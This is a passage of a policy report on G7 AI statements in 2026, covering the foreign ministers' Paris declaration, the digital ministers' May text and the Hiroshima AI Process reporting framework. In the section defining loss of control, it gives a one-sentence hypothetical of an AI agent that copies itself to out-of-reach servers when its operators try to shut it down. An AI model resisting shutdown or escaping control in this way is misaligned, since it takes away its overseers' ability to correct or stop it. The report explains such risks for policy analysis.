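# The G7 foreign ministers on AI security: the Paris declaration of November 2026

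## The G7, its kinds of statement and its 2026 meetings on AI

The Group of Seven, or G7, is an informal forum in which Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union coordinate their policies. Its foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November 2026 and published a joint declaration on 11 November. The declaration opens with Ukraine and the Middle East, and also has a passage on advanced AI and its use for cyberattacks and crime. A Turkish news report, Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026), took its headline from that passage.

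Four other texts from 2026 cover the same subject as the foreign ministers' declaration. Three come from the G7: a declaration by its digital ministers in May, a statement by its leaders in June, and a statement by the chair of the digital ministers' meeting in October. The fourth, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, was signed by a group of governments and AI companies on the day the foreign ministers' meeting opened, but it is not a G7 text. How much weight each of the five texts carries depends partly on who had to agree to it.

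### A club without a treaty

The group began in 1975, after the first oil crisis, when six countries met at Rambouillet in France. Canada joined a year later and the European Commission in 1977, according to the French foreign ministry's guide, *France's action in the G7* (2026). Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it over Crimea. The group first dealt with economic policy and later took up security, terrorism, development and digital technology.

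The G7 has no treaty, offices or staff, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the G7 (Group of Seven)*, and France Diplomatie says it has no legal existence. So it cannot pass a law, fine a company or inspect a laboratory, and nobody can take a member to court for ignoring a promise made there. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* says that G7 decisions are not legally binding but carry considerable political weight, because other countries and international organisations look to them. Germany is a member judging its own group, but its claim has some historical support. France Diplomatie credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering.

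A G7 text has effect only if governments act on it at home or find an organisation with staff to carry it out. The Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for developers of advanced AI, relies on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for this work.

The presidency passes to another member every January. Canada held it in 2025, France holds it in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027; the EU attends but never presides. The presiding country sets the priorities, chooses the guests, and hosts and pays for the meetings, with no secretariat to share the work. *Overcoming global challenges with strong partners*, the German Federal Foreign Office's preview of the November meeting, lists the guests as the foreign ministers of Ukraine, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and South Korea, and the director of the World Food Programme. The guests took part in talks,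 but the declaration's opening sentence names only the seven countries and the EU's High Representative, and the members alone are responsible for the text.

Between summits, the G7 works through tracks, each with its own ministers and working groups. France set up seven for 2026: foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, the digital sector, the environment and home affairs. Together they have almost 60 working groups. The finance track is the oldest and includes central bank governors as well as ministers. The French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026* describes it as the historical heart of the group.

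The G7 has no separate track for AI. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), reproduces a list of the four existing G7 groups through which members could coordinate on frontier AI. Two of them are the digital and technology working group and a group of national cybersecurity agencies. The Cyber Expert Group, with specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, belongs to the finance track under the French presidency, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group belongs to the foreign affairs track. The same concern about AI and hacking can therefore reach ministers through four groups, written up each time by officials with quite different jobs.

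The foreign ministers confer several times a year. The G7 Research Group's *The Road to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit*, a chronology from the University of Toronto, records a telephone call on 6 January and meetings in Munich on 14 February, at Vaux-de-Cernay near Paris on 26 and 27 March, and in New York on 21 September. The ministers also issued joint statements between meetings, on Iran in January and on the Sudanese city of El-Obeid in July. Joint texts from them are routine, but texts with a passage on frontier AI are less so.

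### Joint declarations and chair's statements

G7 texts have many titles (declaration, statement, communiqué, call, summary), but most are one of two kinds. Warren and Koch (2025) distinguish these for leaders' summits in *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024*. A communiqué, whatever its title, is a document that all the leaders negotiated and accepted by consensus. A chair's summary is the host's overview and may include views that some participants did not share. Warren and Koch count 232 communiqués and 22 chair's summaries from the summits of 1975 to 2024, with the first chair's summary issued at Ottawa in 1981. The same distinction applies to ministers' texts. In this report, a "joint declaration" is a text that every minister or leader present has agreed line by line, and a "chair's statement" is one that the presiding country issues on its own responsibility.

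Because everyone must agree, each participant can veto any phrase. Negotiators often haggle until hours before publication (Koch 2017, *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*), and the result is usually cautious wording. When they cannot agree on wording, they have several other options.

G7 members can record a disagreement inside the joint text. WGBH's *G7 summit ends without U.S. joining consensus on climate change* (2017) reported that the leaders' communiqué that year said the United States was reviewing its climate policy and was "not in a position to join the consensus". All seven members, including the United States, accepted that wording. The communiqué was six pages long, compared with 32 the year before.

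Members can also move a difficult subject into a chair's text. Officials preparing the 2025 summit in Canada never drafted a joint statement on the war in Ukraine because they did not think they could find detailed language that all the members would accept. A Canadian official said the plan had always been to cover the war in the summary by Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, according to The Hill Times' *G7 summit wraps without reaching full consensus on Ukraine*. The G7 Research Group's record shows that the leaders did agree on six joint statements about other matters.

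A third option is to publish several narrow documents instead of one comprehensive one. France did this at the Évian summit in June 2026, which ended with nine thematic texts and, for the second year running, no final communiqué. Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026), citing the Japanese agency Kyodo, reports that the organisers dropped the communiqué during the preparations to avoid drawing attention to differences between the United States and its allies. Kyodo attributed this to diplomatic sources.

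A chair's statement gives the host more freedom to report an argument that one member disliked or raise an option that nobody has accepted. The wording still requires tact. After ministerial meetings in Halifax in 2018, the Canadian chair's summary attributed some views to "many" ministers and others to "several", a distinction that gave National Observer's *What is the difference between “many ministers” and “several ministers"?* its title. The French chair's statement of October 2026 similarly distinguishes whose views it reports. According to 春夏冬's account, it attributes one observation to the French presidency alone, while other passages report what the G7 members discussed together.

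If a phrase appears in a joint declaration, all seven governments and the EU were at least willing to accept it. If it appears only in a chair's statement, one government wanted it on the record, and the others may or may not have objected. In either case, the absence of a phrase is harder to interpret, because the published text looks the same whether someone struck the phrase out or nobody proposed it.

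The G7 foreign ministers issued a joint declaration in Paris. Britain published it as the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026). The French presidency's version, France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026), is labelled "Joint statement". The grammar of a text is better evidence of what kind of statement it is than the label. The declaration begins "We, the G7 Foreign Ministers", and the ministers remain its subject. France Diplomatie's *G7 Foreign Ministers’ meeting on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference* (2026), which covers their February meeting, has the weightier-sounding label "Communiqué", but it is France's own third-person description of what the participants discussed.

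So the United States, whose companies build many of the leading models, consented to the AI passage along with everyone else. But that consent may not commit a country to much. Much of the declaration is in the past tense, and its verbs vary widely in strength. On Iran, for instance, the ministers "committed to continuing our coordination", while on Russia's war economy they "discussed increasing pressure", which records a discussion but doesn't commit them to act.

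The Paris Call's titles also make it easy to confuse with the foreign ministers' text. Canada published it as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version is the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Anyone searching for a "Paris declaration" on AI from that week will find both texts. The rest of this report uses "the foreign ministers' declaration" for the ministers' text and "the Paris Call" for the other.

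### Frontier models and the risks attached to them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Models also lose the label as more capable ones appear. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2023, but it no longer is. A rule for frontier models therefore covers a changing set of products, and someone has to keep deciding which ones qualify.

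Diplomats tend to sort the dangers of AI by who or what intends the harm. Misuse is harm done by people who use a model for attacks, crime or weapons. For example, a gang might use a model to find a security hole in a hospital's network and then extort money from the hospital. The model may be working as its makers designed it.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. It can happen without a malicious actor. For example, a company might try to shut down an AI agent running on its servers and find that the agent has copied itself to machines the company cannot reach. The October chair's statement, as 春夏冬 summarises it, also separates unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control from the threat of malicious actors. Police work and checks on customers help against misuse, but they do little about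 a model that goes wrong when an honest user is using it.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sarin, the nerve agent that a Japanese cult released in the Tokyo underground in 1995, is a chemical example. CBRNE adds explosives, such as a home-made truck bomb. This widens the subject considerably, because far more people can obtain the ingredients of a bomb than those of a nuclear warhead. In discussions of AI, the usual fear is that a model could guide someone with little training through steps that once required an expert.

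### "Safety" and "security"

Diplomats writing in English distinguish AI safety from AI security in the same way that aviation does. Aviation safety is about engFailures and pilot error, while aviation security is about people who bring bombs on board. Similarly, AI safety covers harm that nobody intended, including loss of control, and AI security covers hostile people who steal a model, tamper with it or use it as a weapon. In a foreign ministry, "security" also suggests national security, the protection of the state.

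AI safety and AI security overlap. If an attacker tricks a model into ignoring its built-in restrictions, a safety measure has failed and a security problem has followed. Institutions with different names also do much the same work. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed cooperation between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), this includes sharing information on frontier risks and possible joint evaluations. The British institute had "Safety" in its name until February 2025.

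Translation further blurs the distinction between safety and security, so an argument that rests on one word in one language version is weak. French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but specialists in aviation and in nuclear power divide the meanings between them differently. The English title of the Élysée's Paris Call is *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The French title, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), uses only *sécurité*, although the first sentence of the French text uses two adjectives, *sûre* and *sécurisée*.

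Even so, governments choose between the words, and a text can stress security while leaving safety out. The ministers' jobs partly explain this, since foreign ministers deal with hostile states, terrorists and weapons, while digital ministries and regulators normally handle the testing of products before release. The need for consensus is probably another reason. "Safety" has come to suggest rules for AI companies, on which the members differ, while hardly any government objects to stopping hackers. Stressing security lets ministers promise action against people who abuse AI without taking a position on whether its makers can control it.

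A text's title alone does not show which risks it covers. The October chair's statement, for example, has "security" in its title but includes loss of control among its risks.

### The 2026 meetings in order

- 29 May: the digital ministers meet in Paris and issue a ministerial declaration.
- 15–17 June: the leaders meet at Évian-les-Bains and issue nine thematic texts.
- 15 October: the finance ministers and central bank governors meet in Bangkok, as reported in EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).
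- 20 October: the digital ministers meet online, and France issues a chair's statement.
- 9 November: governments and AI companies sign the Paris Call, outside the G7.
- 9–10 November: the foreign ministers meet in Paris; their joint declaration follows on 11 November.

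## The foreign ministers' Paris declaration, 9–10 November

In its 9 November preview of the foreign ministers' meeting in Paris, the German Federal Foreign Office listed the war in Ukraine, the Middle East and AI as the main subjects, and said AI brought both opportunities and risks. The next day France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the G7 had discussed AI and needed a new form of coordination that included foreign ministers, according to Haberler's *Fransa Dışişleri Bakanı Barrot, G7'de yapay zeka için yeni koordinasyon istedi* (2026). The declaration followed on 11 November, with a passage on frontier models near the end.

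### The passage on frontier models

*G7外相がパリで共同宣言* (2026), a report in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, summarises the passage. The ministers recognise that frontier models offer opportunities for science and the economy. They point out that malicious state and non-state actors could misuse the models for cyberattacks, for crime, and to acquire or strengthen CBRNE capabilities. They say they will continue discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels. The newspaper translated the English text itself, so its summary is more reliable for the passage's content than for its exact verbs.

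The opportunities and the dangers often come from the same ability. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank's engineers repair it or help a thief break in. Ministers who want the benefit can't ask developers to remove the ability, so they have to worry about who is using it.

"Non-state actors" is the diplomats' term for groups such as criminal gangs and terrorist organisations. Whether an attacker works for a state affects how other governments can respond. Police can arrest gang members who live somewhere the police can reach, but they can't do much about a hostile government's hackers. Governments resort instead to sanctions, public accusations and deterrence, which are largely the work of foreign ministries. A state may also be able to build its own models or steal someone else's, in which case a company's checks on its customers won't stop it.

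The ministers do not accuse China in the frontier-model passage, which warns of what malicious actors could do with the models and doesn't need to name a culprit. 日本時事新聞 found that they name China in only two places in the declaration, once over its support for Russia and once over its activities east of Taiwan. On Russia, the English text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office condemns the provision of "weapons, military training and dual-use components by China". So the ministers were willing to accuse China by name when they all agreed on the accusation.

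The listed harms overlap, since many cyberattacks are crimes, though "crime" could also include fraud or extortion that involves no hacking. The CBRNE part covers both acquiring a capability and strengthening an existing one. A terrorist group might acquire one for the first time if a model guided it through making a nerve agent. Strengthening applies more to governments than to gangs. North Korea, for instance, already has nuclear weapons, but better missiles or warheads would make it more dangerous.

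All of these harms are forms of misuse. Haberler's report of 11 November likewise mentions malicious actors, cyberattacks and crime. Neither it nor the Japanese summary mentions loss of control, testing models before release, or duties for the companies that build them. This is only weak evidence that the ministers left these subjects out, because both accounts are very short and a journalist might well cut a phrase about testing.

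The two accounts differ on one point. According to Haberler, the ministers stressed the need to strengthen security in the governance of AI, meaning the rules and institutions through which governments and companies direct its development and use. The Japanese summary has nothing equivalent. Haberler's Turkish word for security, *güvenlik*, is used for both national security and safety at work, so the ministers could have wanted better protection against hostile people, more reliable models, or both. Protection against hostile people is more likely, because the rest of the passage mentions malicious actors and weapons.

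### Which verbs commit the ministers

The ministers' verbs vary in strength in the declaration's passages on Ukraine and Iran. In the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, they "decided to step up our financial and material support" for Ukraine's energy supply through the winter. They gave no sum in that sentence, but anyone can check in the spring whether the support increased. On Ukraine's finances for 2027, they only "acknowledged the need" for a coordinated response. They also "took stock of progress" on the air defences they had promised at Évian, but that wording doesn't specify how many had arrived.

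The ministers "reaffirmed our commitment to fully implement the obligations" in the United Nations sanctions on Iran. The Security Council imposed those obligations, so they bind the governments regardless of the declaration. That gives the commitment more weight than a promise to work through the Hiroshima AI Process, which is voluntary.

Most of the frontier-model passage only recognises opportunities and points out dangers, so a government that did nothing about cyberattacks or nerve agents would not be breaking a commitment. The passage still has some value, because seven governments and the EU accepted the same list of dangers, and an official who later proposes a measure against AI-assisted weapons-making can cite that list.

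The only undertaking in the Japanese summary is to continue the discussions, which a government can do by sending officials to meetings. The G7 foreign ministers made a similar promise at Niagara, Canada, in November 2025. In their joint statement, they noted the effects of conflict on irregular migration and "committed to take up these issues" at a future meeting. The Paris declaration includes an item on forced displacement. Such promises can therefore keep a subject on the agenda, but they don't settle what to do about it.

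The choice of forum also limits what the discussions can achieve. The Hiroshima AI Process addresses companies that develop advanced AI, and it can help against misuse if those companies make their models harder to abuse. It has much less influence over a hostile state with its own models. "Other channels" could cover almost anything, including the new coordination Barrot had asked for the day before. But the Japanese summary doesn't mention a new body or a deadline for results.

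Barrot's request suggests he thought the existing arrangements gave foreign ministers too small a role in AI. They already had the Ise-Shima Cyber Group in their own track, but Barrot, who hosted the meeting, still thought AI needed new coordination that included them.

### The sixteenth of 17 items

The declaration has eight regional items followed by nine thematic ones, according to a list of the headings compiled by 日本時事新聞. The regional items are Ukraine, the Middle East, the Indo-Pacific, Sudan, the Horn of Africa, Haiti, Cuba and Venezuela. Frontier models are the second-to-last item overall, between satellite infrastructure and economic security.

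Counting items probably exaggerates AI's share of the declaration, because the items differ so much in length. Ukraine has seven paragraphs. The Middle East item has four on Iran alone, and also covers Yemen, Lebanon, Gaza and Syria.

AI's position near the end of the declaration is weaker evidence of how much it concerned the ministers. The Niagara statement also covered a regional crisis, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, before migration and then maritime security. If such statements routinely put wars and crises first, a technology will appear late however worried the ministers are about it. The German preview, which had no such order to follow, listed AI among the meeting's three main subjects.

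The results the ministers could report on each subject are a better measure of the passage's importance. The Japanese report describes five of the nine thematic items in enough detail to compare them.

| Thematic item | What the ministers reported or promised |
| --- | --- |
| Food security and nutrition | The G7 raised $2.5 billion internationally in 2026 in response to the Middle East crisis |
| Maritime and port security | Stronger protection for undersea cables and energy installations; a new network of ports against drug smuggling, with Brazil and South Korea |
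| Satellite infrastructure | A call for cooperation in sharing information about incidents and practising recovery |
| Frontier models | Continued discussion through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels |
| Economic security and critical minerals | A larger alliance for producing critical minerals; support for a platform that coordinates responses to economic coercion |

The remaining thematic items are United Nations reform and humanitarian aid, forced displacement, malicious hybrid activities, and transnational organised crime. "Hybrid activities" are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation. The ministers gave frontier models a separate item, which makes the subject easier to find and to raise again at the next meeting. They could plausibly have put the models under hybrid activities or organised crime, since they fear both hostile states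 and criminals.

Of the five items in the table, the work on frontier models has produced the least. The port network is a useful comparison because its earlier stages are on record. In March, the ministers planned to set up a task force to work on a network of ports against drug trafficking, according to the agenda in France Diplomatie's *G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Vaux-de-Cernay*. The agenda also included a conference in Martinique on trafficking in the Caribbean, another in Paris on terrorist financing, and talks on critical minerals. By November, less than eight months later, the port network existed and two countries outside the G7 had joined it.

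The ministers may not have been able to do the same for AI. Port authorities are easy to identify, they want to keep drugs out, and they can share information about suspicious containers without first having to agree on definitions. Frontier models belong to a few private companies, several of them in one member country, and the set of models that count as frontier keeps changing. Satellites may be a fairer comparison, since private companies run many of them too. For satellites, the ministers named the parts that need protecting (ground stations, control centres, and the land networks and power supplies that support them) and suggested some practical cooperation. The Japanese summary of the AI passage contains nothing as specific.

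France Diplomatie's *Foreign Ministers' Meeting of G7 Member States at the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay* (2026), on the March meeting, is labelled a "Communiqué" but is France's own account of the talks, like the one it published after the Munich meeting in February. France presented the March meeting as a response to "conflicts and hybrid threats" and as a step towards the Évian summit. The other ministers did not have to agree the wording of this account, whereas they did have to agree the wording of the November declaration.

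### North Korea and other cyber threats

The ministers also cover hacking in the regional part of the declaration. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the Indo-Pacific item they restate their concern about North Korea's cryptocurrency theft and cybercrime, and say that governments need to address the country's illegal dispatch of workers abroad. Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can move without a bank, which makes it useful to a government under heavy financial sanctions, and hackers can steal it from another continent.

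This charge is more definite than anything in the summary of the frontier-model passage, because the ministers name North Korea and treat the thefts as something it already does. The country also fits the AI passage's description of a malicious state actor unusually well, since it has a record of cybercrime and a weapons programme to improve. The Japanese report doesn't say that the ministers made this connection. It lists the thefts under the Indo-Pacific and the misuse of AI under thematic issues.

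The ministers used milder language about North Korea's cybercrime than about its other conduct. They "strongly condemned" its nuclear and missile programmes, in the newspaper's translation, and pressed it to resolve the abductions of Japanese citizens immediately. They also told it to stop helping Russia immediately and to withdraw its troops. They expressed concern about the thefts, but the newspaper's report mentions no new measure to prevent them or recover the money.

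The ministers also addressed cyber defence in the item on Ukraine. They welcomed projects under the Tallinn Mechanism, which Italy chairs and which coordinates foreign help with Ukraine's civilian cyber defences. According to the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, they also declared their solidarity with Ukrainians suffering from Russian attacks and "malicious hybrid activities". A government that wanted to act on the warning about AI and cyberattacks could therefore start with existing work such as the Tallinn Mechanism, before the discussions on frontier models finish.

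In the same text, the ministers are careful with an accusation against a state when only one of them has made the finding. They "recognized the United Kingdom's attribution" of Iranian involvement in an incident on 27 September at RAF Fairford, an air base in England, which acknowledges Britain's accusation without joining it. If a member government blames a foreign state for an attack carried out with a frontier model, its partners could use the same wording. They would then have to decide whether to make the accusation themselves.

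### Press coverage

Turkish media gave the AI passage more prominence than it had in the declaration. Haberler put AI governance in its headline on 11 November, a little over an hour after the British government published the text. Anadolu Ajansı, the state news agency, did much the same with *G7 dışişleri bakanlarından yapay zeka teknolojilerinde güvenlik vurgusu* (roughly, "G7 foreign ministers stress security in AI technologies"). Haberler's report on Barrot on 10 November had also put AI in the headline, ahead of his warning that fighting between the United States and Iran could resume.

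Despite those headlines, Turkish editors may not have considered AI the main result of the meeting. News organisations often divide a long declaration into several stories, and one on AI may have run beside others on Ukraine or Gaza. AI was also fresher news than Ukraine, on which the ministers mostly "reaffirmed" and "reiterated" positions that readers already knew.

The 14 November headline in 日本時事新聞, by contrast, is about China's support for Russia, Chinese activity east of Taiwan, and the abductions. The article's three key points include shipping tolls in the Strait of Hormuz but not AI. The passage on frontier models comes far down the article, after undersea cables and satellites, in a part about the declaration's breadth. The paper calls the Indo-Pacific item the one that concerns Japan most and gives it several paragraphs.

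The foreign ministers' passage is mainly about people who might abuse advanced AI, and neither the Turkish nor the Japanese coverage presents it as an agreement on AI safety. That description better fits the Paris Call, which the Élysée published on the evening of 9 November. Its signatories, including AI companies, wrote of a common responsibility for building advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

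## The digital ministers' declaration of May and the Hiroshima AI Process

In November the foreign ministers promised to continue discussing frontier models through the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7's digital ministers had endorsed the process in Paris on 29 May, in their joint *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026). The declaration has four themes: secure AI, AI adoption for economic growth, the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector, and the protection of minors online. France later drew on it for the October chair's statement.

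### The risks the digital ministers named

The digital ministers describe the risks of AI in two sentences. They write that AI systems may "introduce and be subject to certain risks" from, for example, design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities. They add that malicious actors may misuse the systems to carry out cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They do not list nuclear weapons or explosives, which the foreign ministers included in November.

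The ministers come closest to mentioning loss of control when they refer to "design flaws". The phrase is broad enough to include a system that resists its operators, but it also fits a chatbot that invents court cases or a hiring program that ranks women below men. The ministers never use the word "frontier". They write mostly about "AI systems and models", which could mean almost any AI product.

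The digital ministers ask little of developers. They want to encourage "responsible approaches to development, design and broad adoption", but they don't ask companies to test models before release, report incidents to a government or hold back a dangerous product. They say governments should understand advanced AI and take a "pro-innovation approach" to its risks.

The ministers' main commitment on risk is to start discussions with the OECD and members of an international network of government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. The aim is to make risk assessment methods easier to compare. Comparison is a problem because two companies can both rate a model "low risk" for biological weapons after running quite different tests. National experts will also keep discussing how to detect AI-generated content, and France is contributing an open-source tool that combines several detectors.

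The stated aim of the Hiroshima AI Process has always been "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and the OECD (2026) used that phrase when it launched a new version of the reporting framework the day before the ministers met. The ministers instead wrote "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" twice, and never used "safe" or "safety" under the AI theme. The change was probably deliberate, because they wrote freely about safety in the part on children. It makes no practical difference to companies, which had no binding duties under the old phrase either.

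### Security beside growth

The ministers treat security largely as a condition for selling and using more AI. They write that secure AI "serves as a foundation for accelerating innovation, trust, and adoption". Their three paragraphs on secure AI also cover cancer detection, AI projects in Africa and government purchasing.

The growth theme is the same length but produced more concrete results. The ministers agreed on a shared vocabulary for AI "openness", meaning how much of a model a developer releases for others to run and change. They also announced a tool to help small firms judge whether they are ready to use AI. Openness affects security because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The ministers mention managing "possible risks" only briefly, and their stated worry is that unclear terms could weaken trust and adoption.

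The ministers agreed less on energy and resources. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reports that American reservations made the passage on data centres less ambitious. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) describes months of negotiations that produced only a brief acknowledgement of AI's energy impact. In several places the ministers "note" work by the French presidency, acknowledging it without adopting it. The University of Toronto's copy of the declaration has two stray closing brackets in this passage. Negotiators usually put square brackets around wording they haven't agreed, so these are probably left over from a draft.

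The ministers devoted five paragraphs to children, more space than they gave any other topic, and adopted a separate set of common principles. 春夏冬 counts seven principles, including age checks, parental controls and designing services to be safe from the start. In the paragraphs on children, the ministers also discussed harms from AI, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and chatbots that manipulate or coerce. They were much more specific about these harms than about cyberattacks or weapons.

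### The origin of the process and its code of conduct

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the digital ministers adopted a policy framework that December, and the leaders then endorsed it. *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of gender in AI governance, lists the framework's four parts: analysis of risks and opportunities, guiding principles, a code of conduct, and joint projects.

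The 12 voluntary guiding principles are for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. They include finding and reducing risks, reporting incidents and protecting personal data. The code of conduct, which is also voluntary, gives developers more detailed guidance in 11 "actions".

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first questionnaire for companies, links its questions to those actions, so it gives a good idea of what the code involves. A developer that follows the code looks for risks before release, for example through red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. After release, the developer watches for misuse and shares information about incidents. It publishes what its systems can and can't do, and helps people recognise AI-generated content. It also protects its model weights, the numbers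 produced by training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

The code also covers safety research, technical standards, the handling of personal and copyrighted data, and the use of AI for goals such as health and education. Companies have a lot of discretion over what counts as too dangerous. The first item in the questionnaire is about how each organisation defines "unreasonable risks".

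At first, nobody could tell whether companies were following the code. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 digital ministers committed in the Trento Declaration to developing a way to monitor compliance. The OECD drew up a reporting framework with companies, academics and civil society groups, and ran a pilot that summer. The G7 agreed on the framework's questions at the end of the year, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

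### How a company reports

An organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can report if it is based in an eligible country. Eligible countries are members of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that works with the OECD, and other jurisdictions that have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD's public list of reports includes none from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, one of the leading developers of general-purpose models.

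The organisation then fills in an online questionnaire. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on identifying risks, managing them, publishing information about systems, internal governance, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. One question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, needed only a yes or no. Others were much more demanding, such as those on how it protects unreleased model weights and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. In answering a question about misuse, the organisation could choose which kinds to discuss.

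The organisation has to attest that its answers are accurate. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD publishes each report in full and can ask for extra information that it doesn't publish.

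A blank answer therefore fails the check, but two vague sentences or "not applicable" will pass. Several organisations in the first round answered "not applicable" to multiple questions, in some cases reasonably. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, did so for whole sections, saying it didn't deploy advanced AI systems.

The only penalty is removal from a web page that displays participants' names and logos under the "HAIP Brand". An organisation may lose its place if it gives false information, acts contrary to its report, ignores a request for more information, or goes more than a year without reporting. The OECD doesn't verify answers, so it would probably learn of a false one only from a journalist, a whistleblower or a court case.

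It is much easier to tell when a company's report is overdue. SoftBank's only report dates from April 2025 and Amazon's from October 2025, and both companies were overdue by late November 2026. The OECD's list still included their reports, but it also included old reports from companies that had since filed new ones. The list therefore doesn't show whether the OECD has removed either company from the brand page.

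### Version 2.0 and the growth from 19 to 31

The OECD published the first round of reports, from 19 organisations, in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The total had reached 25 by May 2026. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0, and added four more in November.

Version 2.0 replaced a mostly free-text form with a mix of multiple-choice and written answers. In its launch announcement, the OECD (2026) said it had designed the new version partly for small and medium-sized firms. Model developers, companies that build applications on models, and organisations that only use AI now get different questions. The new form also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue.

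The increase from 19 to 31 organisations understates the turnover, since about half of the 31 were new. France, which held the G7 presidency that year, accounts for most of the net growth. It had no organisations in the first round and nine in October, more than any other country. Japan had seven both times. No organisation based in Britain or Italy has reported under either version, although Italy held the presidency when the G7 developed the framework.

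The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much the framework reveals about frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in October, but so did Paris's public transport operator, RATP, and a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School. A school's account of how it uses AI may help other schools, but a government can learn very little from it about whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent. Mistral AI, a leading French developer, was among the more than 50 organisations that had pledged a report by the end of May, but had not published one by late November.

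### What the reports show, and what they can't

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) made the first broad comparison of the reports, covering 20 submissions. The OECD gave a favourable summary, finding that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. Hersey's *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (2025) stressed how widely the same reports varied, partly because the form had so little structure. The OECD runs the framework and has an interest in its success, and the reports gave it little means of checking what companies had written.

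Bogen and colleagues, at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, studied the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels, so the sample isn't representative. Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund Brookings, and one of the researchers had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. The study is still fairly critical of how large developers report.

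The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described their company as a whole, one focused on specific models, and ten did some of both. Comparing two reports may therefore mean comparing one company's general policy with another's tests of a particular model.

Most organisations didn't distinguish clearly between what they already did and what they were planning or trying out. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Some of the largest model developers relied on links to their own policy documents, which they can change after the OECD publishes the report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than others, despite having more resources.

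Part of the problem was that many questions were about whether an organisation did something, which made it easy to answer yes and add a paragraph about policy. Version 2.0 should help, because multiple-choice answers are easier to compare. But *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new form doesn't require organisations to say which AI risks they face, or which of their precautions deals with which risk.

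Saeri and colleagues also found some evidence of what companies leave out when they can choose what to disclose. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including any Hiroshima reports they found. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with those of people. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the risks companies mentioned most often. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed, so the 15 per cent figure doesn't describe the developers that matter most here.

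Even a detailed and honest report would leave outsiders unsure of the test results. A company may truthfully state that it red-teams every model, but readers still can't tell whether the testers got the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, how many attempts they needed, or whether the company fixed the problem before release. Outside inspectors could answer those questions. As a smaller step, Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies say which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what findings.

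### The case for voluntary reports

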